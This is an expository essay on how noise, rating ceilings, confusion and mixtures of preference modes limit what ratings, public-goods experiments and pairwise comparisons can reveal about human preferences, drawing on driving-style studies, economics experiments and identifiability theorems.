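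Averaging repeated ratings reduces noise only up to a point, after which asking again may add to it. *Assessment of Prediction Techniques* (2017) reports an experiment in which 110 people rated photographs of famous sights in European capitals. After rating the same picture about four times, they began to answer at random.

A person's ratings may also vary between repeats because they have no settled attitude to the question. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), which concerns the human judgements that developers use to train language models, treats low consistency over time as a sign of this. In that case, the ratings are not scattered around a true value, so averaging them would not reveal one.

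Comparisons are noisy too. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of answers from an AI system, then compared the same pairs again three days later. They favoured the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. This was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. Comparing the two learned drives in Basu and colleagues' study was probably closer to the "slightly better" case, if participants could tell the drives apart at all.

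In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts judged paintings both by scoring them and by comparing pairs. They agreed with one another more in the comparisons than in the scores, in at least 14 of 15 combinations of painting category and aesthetic quality. This may be partly because comparisons remove differences in how people use a scale. The result does not show that each expert was more self-consistent when comparing pairs, which matters more for detecting a change within one person.

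### Ceilings

Participants in the driving study rated both learned drives highly, which left little room for higher ratings on the seven-point scale. In the earlier model of noisy rating bands, suppose the top band begins at a reward of 3.

| Reward of the drive | Chance of a 7 |
|---|---|
| 3 | 50% |
| 4 | 73% |
| 5 | 88% |
| 6 | 95% |

Increasing the reward from 3 to 4 raises the chance of a rating of 7 by 23 percentage points, but increasing it from 5 to 6 raises that chance by only 7 percentage points. So if participants thought both learned drives were excellent, a mode could have changed how much they liked them while hardly affecting the ratings.

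### When a changed gap is only a change of scale

Statisticians call it an interaction when the gap between two options depends on the context. Interactions are sensitive to the unit of measurement. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) illustrates this with a 100-kilometre car journey. Speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves about 14. The increases are equal in kilometres per hour but unequal in minutes, and both units are valid.

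Ratings have the same problem, because nobody knows how much reward each step represents. On a scale of agreement, the step from 3 (mild disagreement) to 4 (neutral) could easily represent a larger difference in reward than the step from 5 to 6, where the person already agrees.

Suppose the step from 3 to 4 is worth two units of reward and every other step is worth one. Ratings of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 then correspond to rewards of 0, 2, 3, 4 and 5. In each row of the table, a viewer rates a cautious drive and an assertive drive, first after meeting a courteous driver and then after being cut off.

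| Cautious and assertive ratings after courtesy | Cautious and assertive ratings after a cut-off | Cautious drive's lead in rating points | Cautious drive's lead in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 5 | 4 and 3 | 2, then 1 | 2, then 2 |
| 7 and 5 | 5 and 3 | 2, then 2 | 2, then 3 |
| 6 and 4 | 4 and 5 | 2, then −1 | 2, then −1 |

A researcher who saw only the ratings in the top row would wrongly conclude that the provocation halves the viewer's preference for caution, when the lead in reward stays the same. In the middle row, the same researcher would conclude that nothing has changed, although the preference for caution has grown.

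In the bottom row, the viewer prefers the cautious drive after courtesy and the assertive drive after the cut-off. No rescaling that keeps the ratings in order can remove this reversal, because a 4 will always stay below a 5. The psychologist Geoff Loftus made the general point in 1978, and more than three decades later Wagenmakers and colleagues found that experimental psychologists were still largely unaware of it.

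Some interactions without a reversal also hold on any scale that preserves the order of the ratings. Suppose the cut-off lowers the cautious drive's rating from 6 to 5 and raises the assertive drive's from 3 to 4. The viewer still prefers the cautious drive, but its lead shrinks on every such scale. Harsher marking could not explain this either, since it would lower both ratings.

Basu and colleagues predicted that participants would sometimes rate one learned drive higher and sometimes the other, which is a reversal. Uneven steps on the rating scale alone therefore cannot explain why they found no dependence on mode. A shift that left the same drive rated higher would have been much harder to interpret.

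### Averages that point the wrong way

The guarantee about reversals applies when each reward corresponds to one rating, but it can fail when researchers average noisy ratings. Suppose a viewer's rating equals the reward, except that it cannot exceed 7. A cautious drive always has a reward of 6. The viewer's reaction to an assertive drive varies, so its reward is 9 in half of the viewings and 4 in the rest. The assertive drive has the higher average reward, 6.5, but its average rating is (7 + 4) / 2 = 5.5, which is lower than the cautious drive's 6.

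If being cut off merely made the viewer's reactions more variable, the average ratings could reverse while the average rewards stayed where they were.

Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, show that errors like this are systematic. When researchers treat ratings as ordinary numbers, they can find effects that don't exist, miss real ones, and get the order of two averages backwards. The same errors affect interactions, and averaging several rating questions does not remove them. Domingue and colleagues (2022) found that standard linear models produce spurious interactions when a scale cuts off extreme values or has uneven steps.

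Researchers routinely make this assumption. Liddell and Kruschke searched three leading psychology journals for articles that mentioned such scales, and every article that analysed such ratings treated them as ordinary numbers. In *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, Syiem and Velloso (2026) reviewed 94 papers from a 2024 conference on human–computer interaction and counted 84 t-tests and 71 analyses of variance on ratings and similar data, but only ten uses of the models they recommend. Some statisticians defend treating the total of many rating questions as a number. But Basu and colleagues asked a single question about each drive, and according to Syiem and Velloso, researchers largely agree that treating the answers to a single question this way is inappropriate.

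The recommended models estimate the cut-points between ratings together with the underlying reward, so they can allow for a ceiling and for uneven steps. But they need assumptions about the randomness, usually that it follows a particular curve and has the same spread in every condition. They also typically assume that the cut-points stay the same. If an irritated viewer becomes stricter only about giving a 7, the results may wrongly show a change in preference.

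### Driving styles that varied with the task

An earlier experiment did find that preferences depended on the driving situation. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2017), 15 students drove a simulated course. In a later session, they rode as passengers in automated cars with four driving styles: aggressive, defensive, their own, and another participant's. They did not know that one of the styles was theirs. For each of four driving tasks, they rated how much they would want each style for everyday use, on a seven-point scale.

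The researchers then treated the highest-rated style as the person's preferred style. This uses only the order of the ratings, so uneven steps between ratings don't affect it. To compare styles, they gave each a defensiveness score based on measurements such as following distance and turning speed. Students generally preferred a more defensive style than their own (p = .012). The difference between the preferred style's score and their own also varied with the task (F(3,58) = 4.13, p = .0101). From this, Basu, Yang and colleagues concluded that people's preferences change with the context.

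The F-test therefore compares differences in defensiveness across tasks, not the ratings themselves. This matters because the cars on offer also changed between tasks.

| Task | Score of aggressive car | Score of defensive car |
|---|---|---|
| Changing lanes when the car ahead slows, then merging back | −0.77 | −0.22 |
| Changing lanes around a slow car while another approaches fast | −0.89 | 1.33 |
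| Stopping at a light, then turning left | −1.82 | 0.77 |
| Turning right on a green light | −1.49 | 0.72 |

A hypothetical student scores 0 for their own driving in every task and always rates the defensive car highest. That car is 0.22 less defensive than the student in the first task and 1.33 more defensive in the second. The student has preferred the same kind of car each time, but the difference has changed because the "defensive" car drove less defensively in the first task. Basu, Yang and colleagues note that several students drove more defensively than the automated cars in the first task. Part of the task effect may therefore come from differences between the cars available in each task.

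Even a real effect of task would not show that other drivers' behaviour caused it, because that behaviour changed along with the roads, speeds and manoeuvres. The defensiveness score was also based on different measures in different tasks, such as following distance on the expressway and turning speed at a junction.

A passenger with one fixed reward function could easily want a cautious lane change and a brisk right turn. In the second task, the fast-approaching car makes a lane change more dangerous, so someone who always gives safety the same weight has good reason to want more room. Similarly, Haselberger and colleagues cite several studies in which drivers felt less safe when they met oncoming vehicles, particularly trucks, and moved away from the centre of their lane. To show that rudeness or courtesy changes a preference, researchers would have to keep the road, risks and available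 manoeuvres the same and vary only how another driver had behaved.

Researchers also cannot settle the matter by asking people whether their preferences shift. The students said beforehand that they varied their driving with traffic and road conditions, averaging 3 on a scale from 1 ("vary always") to 7 ("don't vary at all"). But on each task, 46% to 67% of them failed to pick out their own driving from the four styles. The style they preferred correlated strongly with the one they thought was theirs (0.86), which correlated only moderately with how they had actually driven (0.40).

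## Whether responding to others survives a control for misunderstanding

Economists can vary how other people behave while keeping the options and payoffs the same. In the public goods game, many people give more when other group members give more, which is called conditional cooperation. But someone who misunderstands the game can respond the same way as someone who wants to reciprocate, so economists have looked for ways to tell the two apart.

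### The game and the strategy method

In the usual version, four people each receive 20 units of money and decide how many to contribute to a shared project. Every contributed unit pays 0.4 units to each member, including the contributor, so a member's earnings are

earnings = 20 − own contribution + 0.4 × total contributions

Contributing one unit costs the contributor 0.6 and gives the other three members 1.2 between them. If nobody contributes, everyone earns 20, and if everyone contributes everything, everyone earns 32. Someone who keeps everything while the others contribute everything earns 44, and the others earn 24 each.

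The others' contributions affect how much a member earns, but not the cost of contributing. A person who cares only about their own earnings should therefore contribute nothing, whatever the others do.

In ordinary play, people's contributions depend partly on what they expect others to contribute. In 2001, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr introduced a "strategy method" that removes this guesswork. Each participant makes one ordinary contribution and fills in a table of how much they would contribute if the other three gave an average of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 20. The researchers then draw one member of the group at random and take that person's contribution from the table. Any row may count, so participants have a reason to take every row seriously.

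A meta-analysis that Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026) cite in *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* classified 61% of people as conditional cooperators and 19% as free riders, who contribute nothing however much others contribute. Another 10% increased their contributions as others contributed more, up to a point, and then reduced them.

The table shows participants what the others contribute, so different guesses about those contributions cannot explain why their answers vary between rows. But participants may still misunderstand how contributions turn into earnings.

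### Replacing the other players with computers

Houser and Kurzban (2002), in *Revisiting kindness and confusion in public goods experiments*, grouped people with computer players and told them so. Computers gain nothing from a contribution, so concern for the other players' welfare cannot explain people's contributions. Ferraro and Vossler later combined this control with the strategy method, as did Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016) in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*. In both studies, people fell into much the same types as in experiments with human partners. However, the studies had only 40 and 72 participants, who filled in the strategy-method table only for computer partners.

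In *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference*, Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin (2022) had 845 people in Lausanne fill in the table twice, once for human partners and once for computers. They told participants that each computer would contribute a random amount between 0 and 20. Before the computer version, participants had to click a button to confirm they understood that they were in a group with only the computer.

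| | With people | With computers |
|---|---|---|
| Average contribution, out of 20 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Conditional cooperators | 76% | 69% |
| Free riders | 10% | 17% |

Participants contributed 89% as much to computers as to people. A person who cares about fairness and understands the game should cooperate conditionally with people and give computers nothing, but only 7% of participants did so. Another 9% gave nothing to either, and 65% cooperated conditionally with both. Among those who gave anything to people, 24% entered the same contributions for computers as for people in all 21 rows.

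The researchers also tested whether empty boxes were prompting people to contribute. They gave 64 participants a table already filled with zeros, so that contributing took effort as well as money. Even so, 70% of them gave something to the computers.

These figures show that a rising table is poor evidence of concern for others, but they don't show that only 7% of people have such concern. Someone who responds strongly to people and weakly to computers counts as a conditional cooperator in both versions. Misunderstanding may also hide concern for others. A participant who mistakenly thinks that matching the others earns the most money will match people and computers alike, whether or not they care about others, so we cannot tell whether they would still match people after learning the truth.

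### A mistake that looks like fairness

According to Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin, many participants wrongly believe that the most profitable contribution in the game depends on what the others contribute. This mistake can produce conditional cooperation even in people who have no concern for others.

Suppose a participant thinks that the project pays each member 1.6 times the smallest contribution in the group. The other three contribute 10 each.

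| Own contribution | Actual earnings | Earnings under the mistaken rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 20 |
| 5 | 29 | 23 |
| 10 | 26 | 26 |
| 15 | 23 | 21 |
| 20 | 20 | 16 |

The participant contributes 10 because that appears to earn the most. If the others contributed 5 each, the same reasoning would lead the participant to contribute 5. This selfish participant's table would match the others' contributions in every row, as would the table of someone who wants everyone to contribute equally.

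Random error doesn't produce this pattern. People who filled in the rows at random would contribute about 10 on average in every row, so their contributions would not rise with the others'. If some participants answered at random and the rest responded to others' contributions, the random answers would weaken the average response.

A stable false belief, like a bias in valuations, persists when questions are repeated, so it is not noise in the narrow sense. In Manski's terms, it affects choices through expectations.

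Researchers can easily miss confusion if they assume that it makes choices random. *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* (2024) argues that confusion did not drive its results, partly because contributions were not spread evenly over the possible amounts. Only 2.8% of participants said they had not fully understood the task, and excluding them made no difference. But participants who believed the mistaken rule above would also produce uneven contributions, and they would probably say they had understood the task.

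### Learning and switching over several rounds

When people play the game repeatedly, contributions usually start well above zero and then fall. People may be reducing their contributions because others give less than they do (conditional cooperation), or because they are gradually learning that contributing loses them money (confusion). Burton-Chellew and West (2021), in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, examined 237 games and favour the second explanation.

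In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) tested the two explanations by varying whether participants saw their own earnings and whether they could respond to the others' contributions. Contributions fell most when people saw their earnings, whether or not they had information about the others. Anyone who knows the formula and their own contribution can work out the group's total from their earnings, or their earnings from the total. Participants who fully understood the game should therefore have had little reason to respond differently to the two kinds of information. More than half of all participants also said they were trying to make as much money as possible for themselves.

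Some of the unexplained behaviour in these games may not be confusion. Earlier studies that sorted players into types often left between a fifth and a third of them in categories such as "confused" or "others". Hausladen and colleagues analysed 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people with a hidden-state model like those used for mice, in which each player switches between a cooperative and an uncooperative intention. They classified 21.4% of players as "Switchers", who often reversed their intentions. This suggests that some apparently erratic play has a structure. But the model describes every player in terms of these intentions, so it cannot distinguish Switchers who are reacting to others from those who are testing strategies to find out how the game works.

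### Training participants better

If misunderstanding causes conditional cooperation, better instruction should reduce it. In *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) gave participants more training in two experiments. Participants contributed significantly more when playing with humans than with computers, and the mix of behavioural types also differed significantly between the two conditions. Wang and colleagues concluded that social preferences, not confusion, play a crucial role when people play with other people.

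Their participants had to answer every quiz question correctly before continuing. Afterwards, the researchers asked how much a player should contribute to maximise their own benefit if the others had contributed 30 in total. Only 2.5% misunderstood in the first experiment and 4% in the second.

Two published letters disputed the conclusion. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, pointed out that 74% of participants in the second experiment gave the wrong answer to another question, which asked whether the contribution that earns a player the most in a round depends on what the others contribute. The correct answer is no. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West had used the same question in 2016.

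Strømland and colleagues suggest that people may correctly say "nothing" when the others' total is fixed at 30, but still believe that in the actual game their own contribution can influence what the others contribute. This belief would be less of a problem in the strategy method, where each row states the others' average. Some hurried readers may also have misread the question and answered yes because their earnings do depend on the others' contributions. The 74% is therefore probably too high an estimate of how many people misunderstood the table, and the 4% may be too low.

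A much larger study by Fosgaard, Hansen and Wengström is harder to dismiss. Strømland and colleagues report that about 40% of its 2,042 participants wrongly answered a question similar to the one Wang and colleagues used, even after passing a quiz. Confusion also substantially affected how many participants fell into each behavioural type.

In the other letter, *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior* (2024), Fosgaard and Wengström object that Wang and colleagues did not include a group with ordinary instructions, so nobody can tell whether the training reduced confusion. They also note that participants still cooperated substantially with computers. Measured confusion also depends on the wording, since in their earlier work it changed when participants took money from the project instead of giving to it.

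Wang and colleagues argue in the titles of *Reply to Strømland et al.* (2024) and *Reply to Fosgaard and Wengström* (2024) that researchers should not use confusion to explain cooperation. In the first title, they add that researchers should minimise it instead. That is sensible advice for new experiments, but it doesn't show how much confusion affected the old ones.

The two sides' results also differ less than their conclusions. Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin too found a significant difference between contributions to people and to computers, though it was only 0.8 units out of 20. A significant difference shows that people respond to human partners in some way they don't respond to computers, but not that the rest of their response reflects a preference about others.

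### Telling participants the best strategy

Granulo and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, tried a more direct approach. They gave 93 students in Munich either standard instructions or the same instructions plus a paragraph explaining that contributing nothing maximises a person's own income whatever the others do, and that the group earns most when everyone contributes everything. The students played in groups of three, and each contributed unit paid 0.5 to every member.

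| | Standard instructions | Best strategies explained |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators | 60% | 67% |
| Free riders | 13% | 18% |
| Extra contribution per extra unit from the others | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Average single contribution, out of 20 | 9.2 | 8.0 |

Neither these differences nor the differences in contributions over ten further rounds were statistically significant. Granulo and colleagues conclude that confusion about the best strategy is unlikely to explain cooperation. If confusion did explain it, the share of conditional cooperators should have fallen once people learned that contributing loses them money.

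However, the paragraph may not have improved understanding much. Students who read it answered 81% of the control questions correctly, compared with 75% for students who did not, and the difference was not significant. The experiment was also small, so it had an 80% chance of detecting an effect on the average single contribution only if that effect was at least 3.8 units, or about 40% of the amount contributed under standard instructions.

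Longer explanations can even reduce understanding. In an online experiment reported in *Is intuition really cooperative?* (2018), 43% of people who read short instructions understood both what was best for themselves and what was best for the group, compared with 32% of those who read longer instructions with numerical examples. An additional learning tool raised the figure to only 51%.

### Games in which matching can hurt everyone

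Another approach keeps the human partners but changes the payoffs. In *The sophistication of conditional cooperators* (2022), Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy had participants fill in tables for four games. One was the standard game. In the other three, players earned the most by contributing more than zero, so contributing too little reduced everyone's earnings.

In one of these games, a player always earned most by contributing 7 out of 20. If the other three players contribute 3 each, a player who matches them earns £16.19, while one who contributes 7 earns £16.67 and gives each of the others an extra £1.60. Nobody who understands the game and wants to help themselves or the group should match. If the others contribute 12 each, however, a cooperative player has a reason to match them, because contributing 12 instead of 7 costs the player 75p and gives each of the others an extra £2.

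About a quarter of participants were "strong" conditional cooperators, who matched the others' contributions almost exactly in the standard game. In the new games, most of them matched when it increased the group's earnings and otherwise chose the contribution that earned them the most. Neither a rule of copying others nor a belief that matching always pays can explain this. It is good evidence that these people understood the game and wanted to cooperate with those who cooperated.

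But this evidence covers a minority. The usual definition of conditional cooperators also includes people who respond to others only loosely, and they may be more confused than people who match others exactly.

### Dividing the response among its causes

Katuščák and Miklánek (2022), in *What drives conditional cooperation in public good games?*, estimated how much of people's response to others comes from each of four sources. Reciprocity means repaying kind or unkind intentions. Conformity means following what others do. Inequality aversion means wanting to reduce differences in earnings, however they arose. The fourth, "residual factors", covers everything else, mainly confusion and anchoring, where an irrelevant number influences someone's answer.

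The 191 participants in Prague each had 10 tokens and played in groups of four. Every contributed token paid 0.75 to each member, which made contributing cheaper than in the usual game. Each participant filled in four tables, and the researchers changed what the number in each row represented.

| What the number represented | Extra contribution per extra unit | Motive removed at this step | Share of the full response |
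|---|---|---|---|
| Average that the other members chose to contribute | 0.495 | None | |
| Average chosen by three outsiders and assigned to the other members | 0.492 | Reciprocity | 0.5% |
| Average of random contributions assigned to the other members | 0.440 | Conformity | about 10% |
| Average of random numbers unrelated to anyone's contribution | 0.322 | Inequality aversion | 24% |

In the last table, the numbers contained no information about the other members, but participants still contributed more when the number was higher. This response was 65% as large as the original. The other members were all human and received real money in every version, so doubts about who benefits from a computer's earnings cannot explain it.

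Katuščák and Miklánek considered whether participants had failed to notice that the last table was different. Those who saw it before the other three responded even more strongly, at 0.473. The researchers then recruited 120 new people, gave each of them only the first or the last kind of table, and stated explicitly that the random numbers had no connection with the others' contributions. The response to the last kind of table was now 59% as strong as the response to the first, or 45% among people who answered every quiz question correctly. Counting conditional cooperators instead of measuring the strength of the response gave 43% for this last group.

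Katuščák and Miklánek conclude that residual factors account for at least 40% of conditional cooperation in the laboratory. But the 45% estimate has a standard error of 13 percentage points, so the data are compatible with anything from about 20% to 70%, including shares below that minimum.

The calculation also assumes that the four causes add up without overlapping. Suppose someone would follow any number in the table out of confusion, but would also match the other members out of fairness if they understood the game. Their answers are the same in the last two tables, so the method attributes nothing to fairness and everything to residual factors. Overlaps of this kind make the method overestimate the role of confusion.

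Reciprocity had almost no effect here, although others' intentions mattered in the studies of mean offers and kind moves that support reciprocity models. Katuščák and Miklánek point out that people in a public goods game cannot direct their contributions at a particular person. Generous members also gain when everyone is more generous, even if nobody repays them, so there may be less reason to feel guilty about keeping the money. The earlier experiments are a closer comparison for a driver who blocks the car that has just cut in, because the driver can retaliate against one person.

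Most of the response that residual factors don't explain came from inequality aversion, which is a response to outcomes. When a computer chose the other members' contributions at random, people's full response to those contributions fell by only about 11%. This fits a stable preference about how much each person ends up with better than a preference that shifts because others have behaved well or badly.

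Fallucchi and colleagues instead attribute the behavior of their strong conditional cooperators to a social norm of doing one's share, and argue against inequality aversion. The two sets of results may be compatible, because a person who follows such a norm might also match contributions that a computer had assigned to the other members. Katuščák and Miklánek would count this as inequality aversion.

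### Cooperating with machines out of habit

People may contribute to a project shared with computers for reasons other than misunderstanding. Wang and colleagues suggest that they may be following social norms. Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin consider that evolution or experience may have made cooperation so automatic that people cooperate even when nobody benefits. They cite a study in which people who said they had treated the computers like humans contributed more to them. But confused participants who based their contributions on their partner's, whether human or computer, might say the same.

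Participants may also have suspected that real people would receive the money, although the laboratory forbids deception. Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin reply that people who are told they have human partners may likewise suspect that the partners are computers.

They also argue that no utility function is consistent with giving to computers. This is true of functions that depend only on how much money people receive, but a person may also care about how they themselves act. Sen's polite guest leaves the last apple out of good manners, and someone might want to do their share in any group, even a group of machines. If they still want to contribute when they know that each unit costs them 0.6 and helps nobody, they have a preference for contributing.

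A habit that a person would abandon after a moment's thought is different from a preference, because it makes them choose an option they don't want more than the alternative. Both would produce the same answers in the table, so researchers would have to explain the consequences and see whether people change their minds. Lichtenstein and Slovic did something similar with their gamblers.

The distinction between a habit and a preference matters for working out what people value. If a habit makes people give to computers, it probably also accounts for some of what they give to other people, so anyone who treats those contributions as a measure of how much people care about their partners will overestimate it. The distinction may not matter to someone who only wants to predict contributions, because a habit can be as regular as a preference.

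A recent experiment suggests that people treat groups that include an AI much as they treat all-human ones. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, analysed 236 people who played ten rounds in groups of three humans and one computer program. The researchers told some groups that the program was a human and others that it was an AI. Participants saw only the group's total contribution, and they tended to give more after rounds in which the group had given more. The label changed average contributions by less than 5% of the money each person received per round.

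In earlier experiments with pairs, people usually cooperated less with machines than with humans. Mutzner and colleagues suggest that the human or AI label mattered less in their groups because participants could not see what each member had contributed. Two other humans also benefited from every contribution, so participants had a reason to cooperate whatever they thought of the AI. The result therefore cannot distinguish concern for those two people from habit or confusion.

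## What comparisons, repeats and sequences can reveal

Control conditions, such as computer partners, help separate explanations by changing what people know or whom they are dealing with. Researchers can also change the kind of answer they collect, since some kinds cannot distinguish modes from noise no matter how many answers are collected.

### Two modes that look like coin flips

Suppose a driver is calm half the time and hurried the other half, and the hurried weights are the calm weights with their signs reversed. If option A leads option B by a reward of d in calm mode, it trails by d in hurried mode. Under the noisy-rational model, the driver chooses A with probability

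½ × 1 / (1 + exp(−d)) + ½ × 1 / (1 + exp(d)) = ½

because the two fractions always add up to 1. This holds for any d, so the driver chooses each option half the time in every possible comparison. Someone with no preferences who answers at random does the same. Asking more questions doesn't help, and neither does choosing them more cleverly.

In the earlier example, the calm and hurried modes both gave positive weight to clearance and to progress, so they were not exact opposites. If one option had led by 3 points on both features, the driver would have chosen it 96% of the time in either mode, which would rule out random answers.

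Pairwise comparisons alone also cannot distinguish a driver who splits time unevenly between opposite modes from one who sometimes stops paying attention. A driver who is calm 80% of the time and has the opposite preferences the rest of the time gives the same comparisons as one who is calm 60% of the time and otherwise answers at random. For instance, if a calm driver chooses A 90% of the time, both drivers choose A 74% of the time overall.

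### Why the theorems seem to disagree

A mixture model treats each answer as coming from one of several reward functions, without a record of which one. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (Zhao and Xia, 2019) proves that a mixture of two reward functions is not identifiable from pairwise comparisons alone. *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that it is identifiable from these comparisons if there are at least five options.

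Both results are correct because they use different standards. Zhao and Xia require strict identifiability, which allows no exceptions, so a single failure like the one above is enough to disprove it. Zhang and colleagues require only generic identifiability, which allows exceptions of "measure zero". A line drawn on a sheet of paper has measure zero because it has no area, so a point chosen at random would almost certainly miss it. Similarly, two sets of weights chosen at random would almost never be exact opposites.

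Five options are needed because we need at least as many choice rates as unknowns. Five options form ten pairs, so unlimited data would give us ten choice rates. Only differences in reward matter, so each of the two modes has four unknown rewards. The share of time spent in one of the modes is also unknown, which makes nine unknowns in total. With four options, there would be six choice rates and seven unknowns.

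Having enough equations does not guarantee a single solution, so Zhang and colleagues rewrote the problem as polynomial equations and used algebra software to solve them for one set of values. The only solutions were the true values and the same values with the modes' labels swapped. They then used algebraic geometry to extend this result to all values except a set of measure zero.

The theorem doesn't fully cover the driving model. It treats the split between modes as unknown, so an exact 50:50 split could fall among the exceptions. Zhang and colleagues worked through only one known split, 70:30, though they say the same procedure can check others. They also let each option have any reward, whereas roboticists calculate rewards from a few features. With many options, the rewards that a few features can produce form a set of measure zero, so someone would have to prove separately that they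 are not exceptions.

### Identifiable but out of reach

Identifiability assumes unlimited data. In practice, comparisons often reveal a second mode only through small inconsistencies between choice rates.

Suppose a driver is in calm mode half the time and hurried mode the other half. In calm mode, A's reward is 1 higher than B's, and B's is 1 higher than C's. In hurried mode, the driver is indifferent between all three. Overall, the driver chooses A over B 61.6% of the time, B over C equally often, and A over C 69.0% of the time. A single reward function with gaps of 0.47 between A and B and between B and C matches the first two rates, but it predicts 71.9% for A over C.

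The only evidence of a second mode is therefore a difference of three percentage points. To make that difference twice its standard error, a researcher would need about 2,700 answers to each of the three questions, or 8,100 in total. The general model in the driving study used 50 hierarchical queries, which gave 100 answers. Even 8,100 answers would show only that one reward function does not fit, and estimating both modes would take more.

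Fang and colleagues call mixtures of this kind "notoriously difficult to analyze". Zhang and colleagues leave open whether researchers can learn them from pairs with a number of answers that grows only moderately with the size of the problem. More is known about larger choice sets. Tang (2020) reports in *Learning an arbitrary mixture of two multinomial logits* that researchers can learn two equally common modes from comparisons and three-way choices, and that halving the error takes about four times as many answers. Tang's own method handles modes that are not equally common, but the number of answers it needs also grows with the cube of the number of options, so doubling the options multiplies it by eight. These growth rates do not give the number of answers a particular study needs.

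### Three-way choices and rankings

A third option can reveal modes that comparisons of two options hide. Zhang and colleagues reproduce an example by Chierichetti, Kumar and Tomkins, which we can adapt to a choice among a cautious, a moderate and an assertive car. The table shows three possible explanations of a driver's answers. In explanations with two modes, the driver spends half the time in each, and each mode separates the moderate car from the others strongly enough to produce a 75:25 split in a comparison.

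| Explanation | Any comparison of two cars | Cautious, from all three | Moderate, from all three | Assertive, from all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 50:50 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| One mode favours caution, the other assertiveness | 50:50 | 38% | 23% | 38% |
| One mode favours both extremes, the other the moderate car | 50:50 | 31% | 37% | 31% |

In the middle row, the moderate car does about as well as either rival when compared one-on-one, but it is rarely the favourite of the three because in each mode people like another car better. Comparisons between two cars never show how rarely it is the favourite.

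Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) make the general case for richer answers in a paper subtitled *The Necessity of Ternary Preferences*. According to the summary in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), they argue that researchers cannot always separate groups with different preferences using two-way comparisons without further structure. This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' theorem, which assumes exactly two modes. With five options, a third mode would raise the number of unknowns from nine to 14, while the number of choice rates would stay at ten.

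A full ranking contains even more information, because it links several judgements made in the same mode. In the usual model of rankings, Plackett–Luce, the person applies the noisy-rational rule repeatedly, choosing a favourite from all the options, then a favourite from those that remain, and so on. In the example with opposed modes, "cautious, moderate, assertive" and its exact reverse make up 54% of rankings, compared with 33% if answers were random.

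Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, used this idea to teach robots several reward functions at once. In one of their examples, a robot has to put a banana on one of three shelves, and users disagree about which. They rely on a theorem that M modes are generically identifiable from rankings of K options if

M ≤ ⌊(K − 2) / 2⌋!

where the brackets mean rounding down and the exclamation mark denotes a factorial. Rankings of four or five options guarantee only one mode, six options guarantee two, eight guarantee six, and ten guarantee 24. Myers and colleagues extended the theorem to cases where the K options come from a larger collection, so that the robot can choose which ones to ask about.

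The theorem comes from Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016). For two modes, its general formula gives rankings of six options, but *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* also proves that rankings of four are enough, with no exceptions. It shows that rankings of three are not enough to rule out every failure, even though three-way choices separate the explanations in the table.

People don't have to rank every option. Zhao and Xia prove that two modes are strictly identifiable if people name their top two options in order and also answer pairwise comparisons. Single choices from sets of two, three and four options also work.

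Researchers who ignore these limits may mistake one possible description of their data for the only one. Zhao and colleagues mention an earlier analysis of an Irish election that sorted voters into four blocs based on how they ranked five candidates. With four groups and five options, strict identifiability fails and the generic guarantee doesn't apply, so a different set of blocs might have fitted the votes equally well.

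These theorems also require the person to stay in one mode while ranking. Someone who ranks driving videos has to watch them all, and in the reward-dynamics model each video can change the viewer's mode. If it does, a single ranking mixes several modes, and the theorems don't apply.

### One percentage, three populations

The theorems so far assume a particular choice rule. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, ask what answers can show without one. They consider one question at a time and assume each person favours A, favours B or has no preference. An ordinary comparison forces people with no preference to choose, and in the model they are equally likely to pick A or B.

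Suppose half the answers favour A. Everyone might be answering at random. Half the people might always want A and the other half always want B. Or nobody might have a preference, and the forced choice might be hiding their indifference. If the answers are anonymous and each person answers once, all three populations produce the same data.

Saravanan and colleagues use three numbers to describe a population. If we score A as +1, B as −1 and no preference as 0, then μ is the average answer, and an ordinary comparison produces A with probability (1 + μ)/2. The persistent component, τ, is the variance across people of their long-run average answers, so it measures stable differences between them. The third number, α, is the probability that someone has no preference.

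They prove that anonymous comparisons determine μ and nothing else about the population. Any values of τ and α are possible if they satisfy

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

For example, if 70% of answers favour A, μ is 0.4. Everyone might choose A 70% of the time, which makes τ zero. Or 70% of people might always choose A and the rest always choose B, which makes τ 0.84. Or 40% might always choose A while the other 60% have no preference and split evenly. No statistical test on these data can reliably tell such populations apart, and in the worst case any test does no better than a coin toss.

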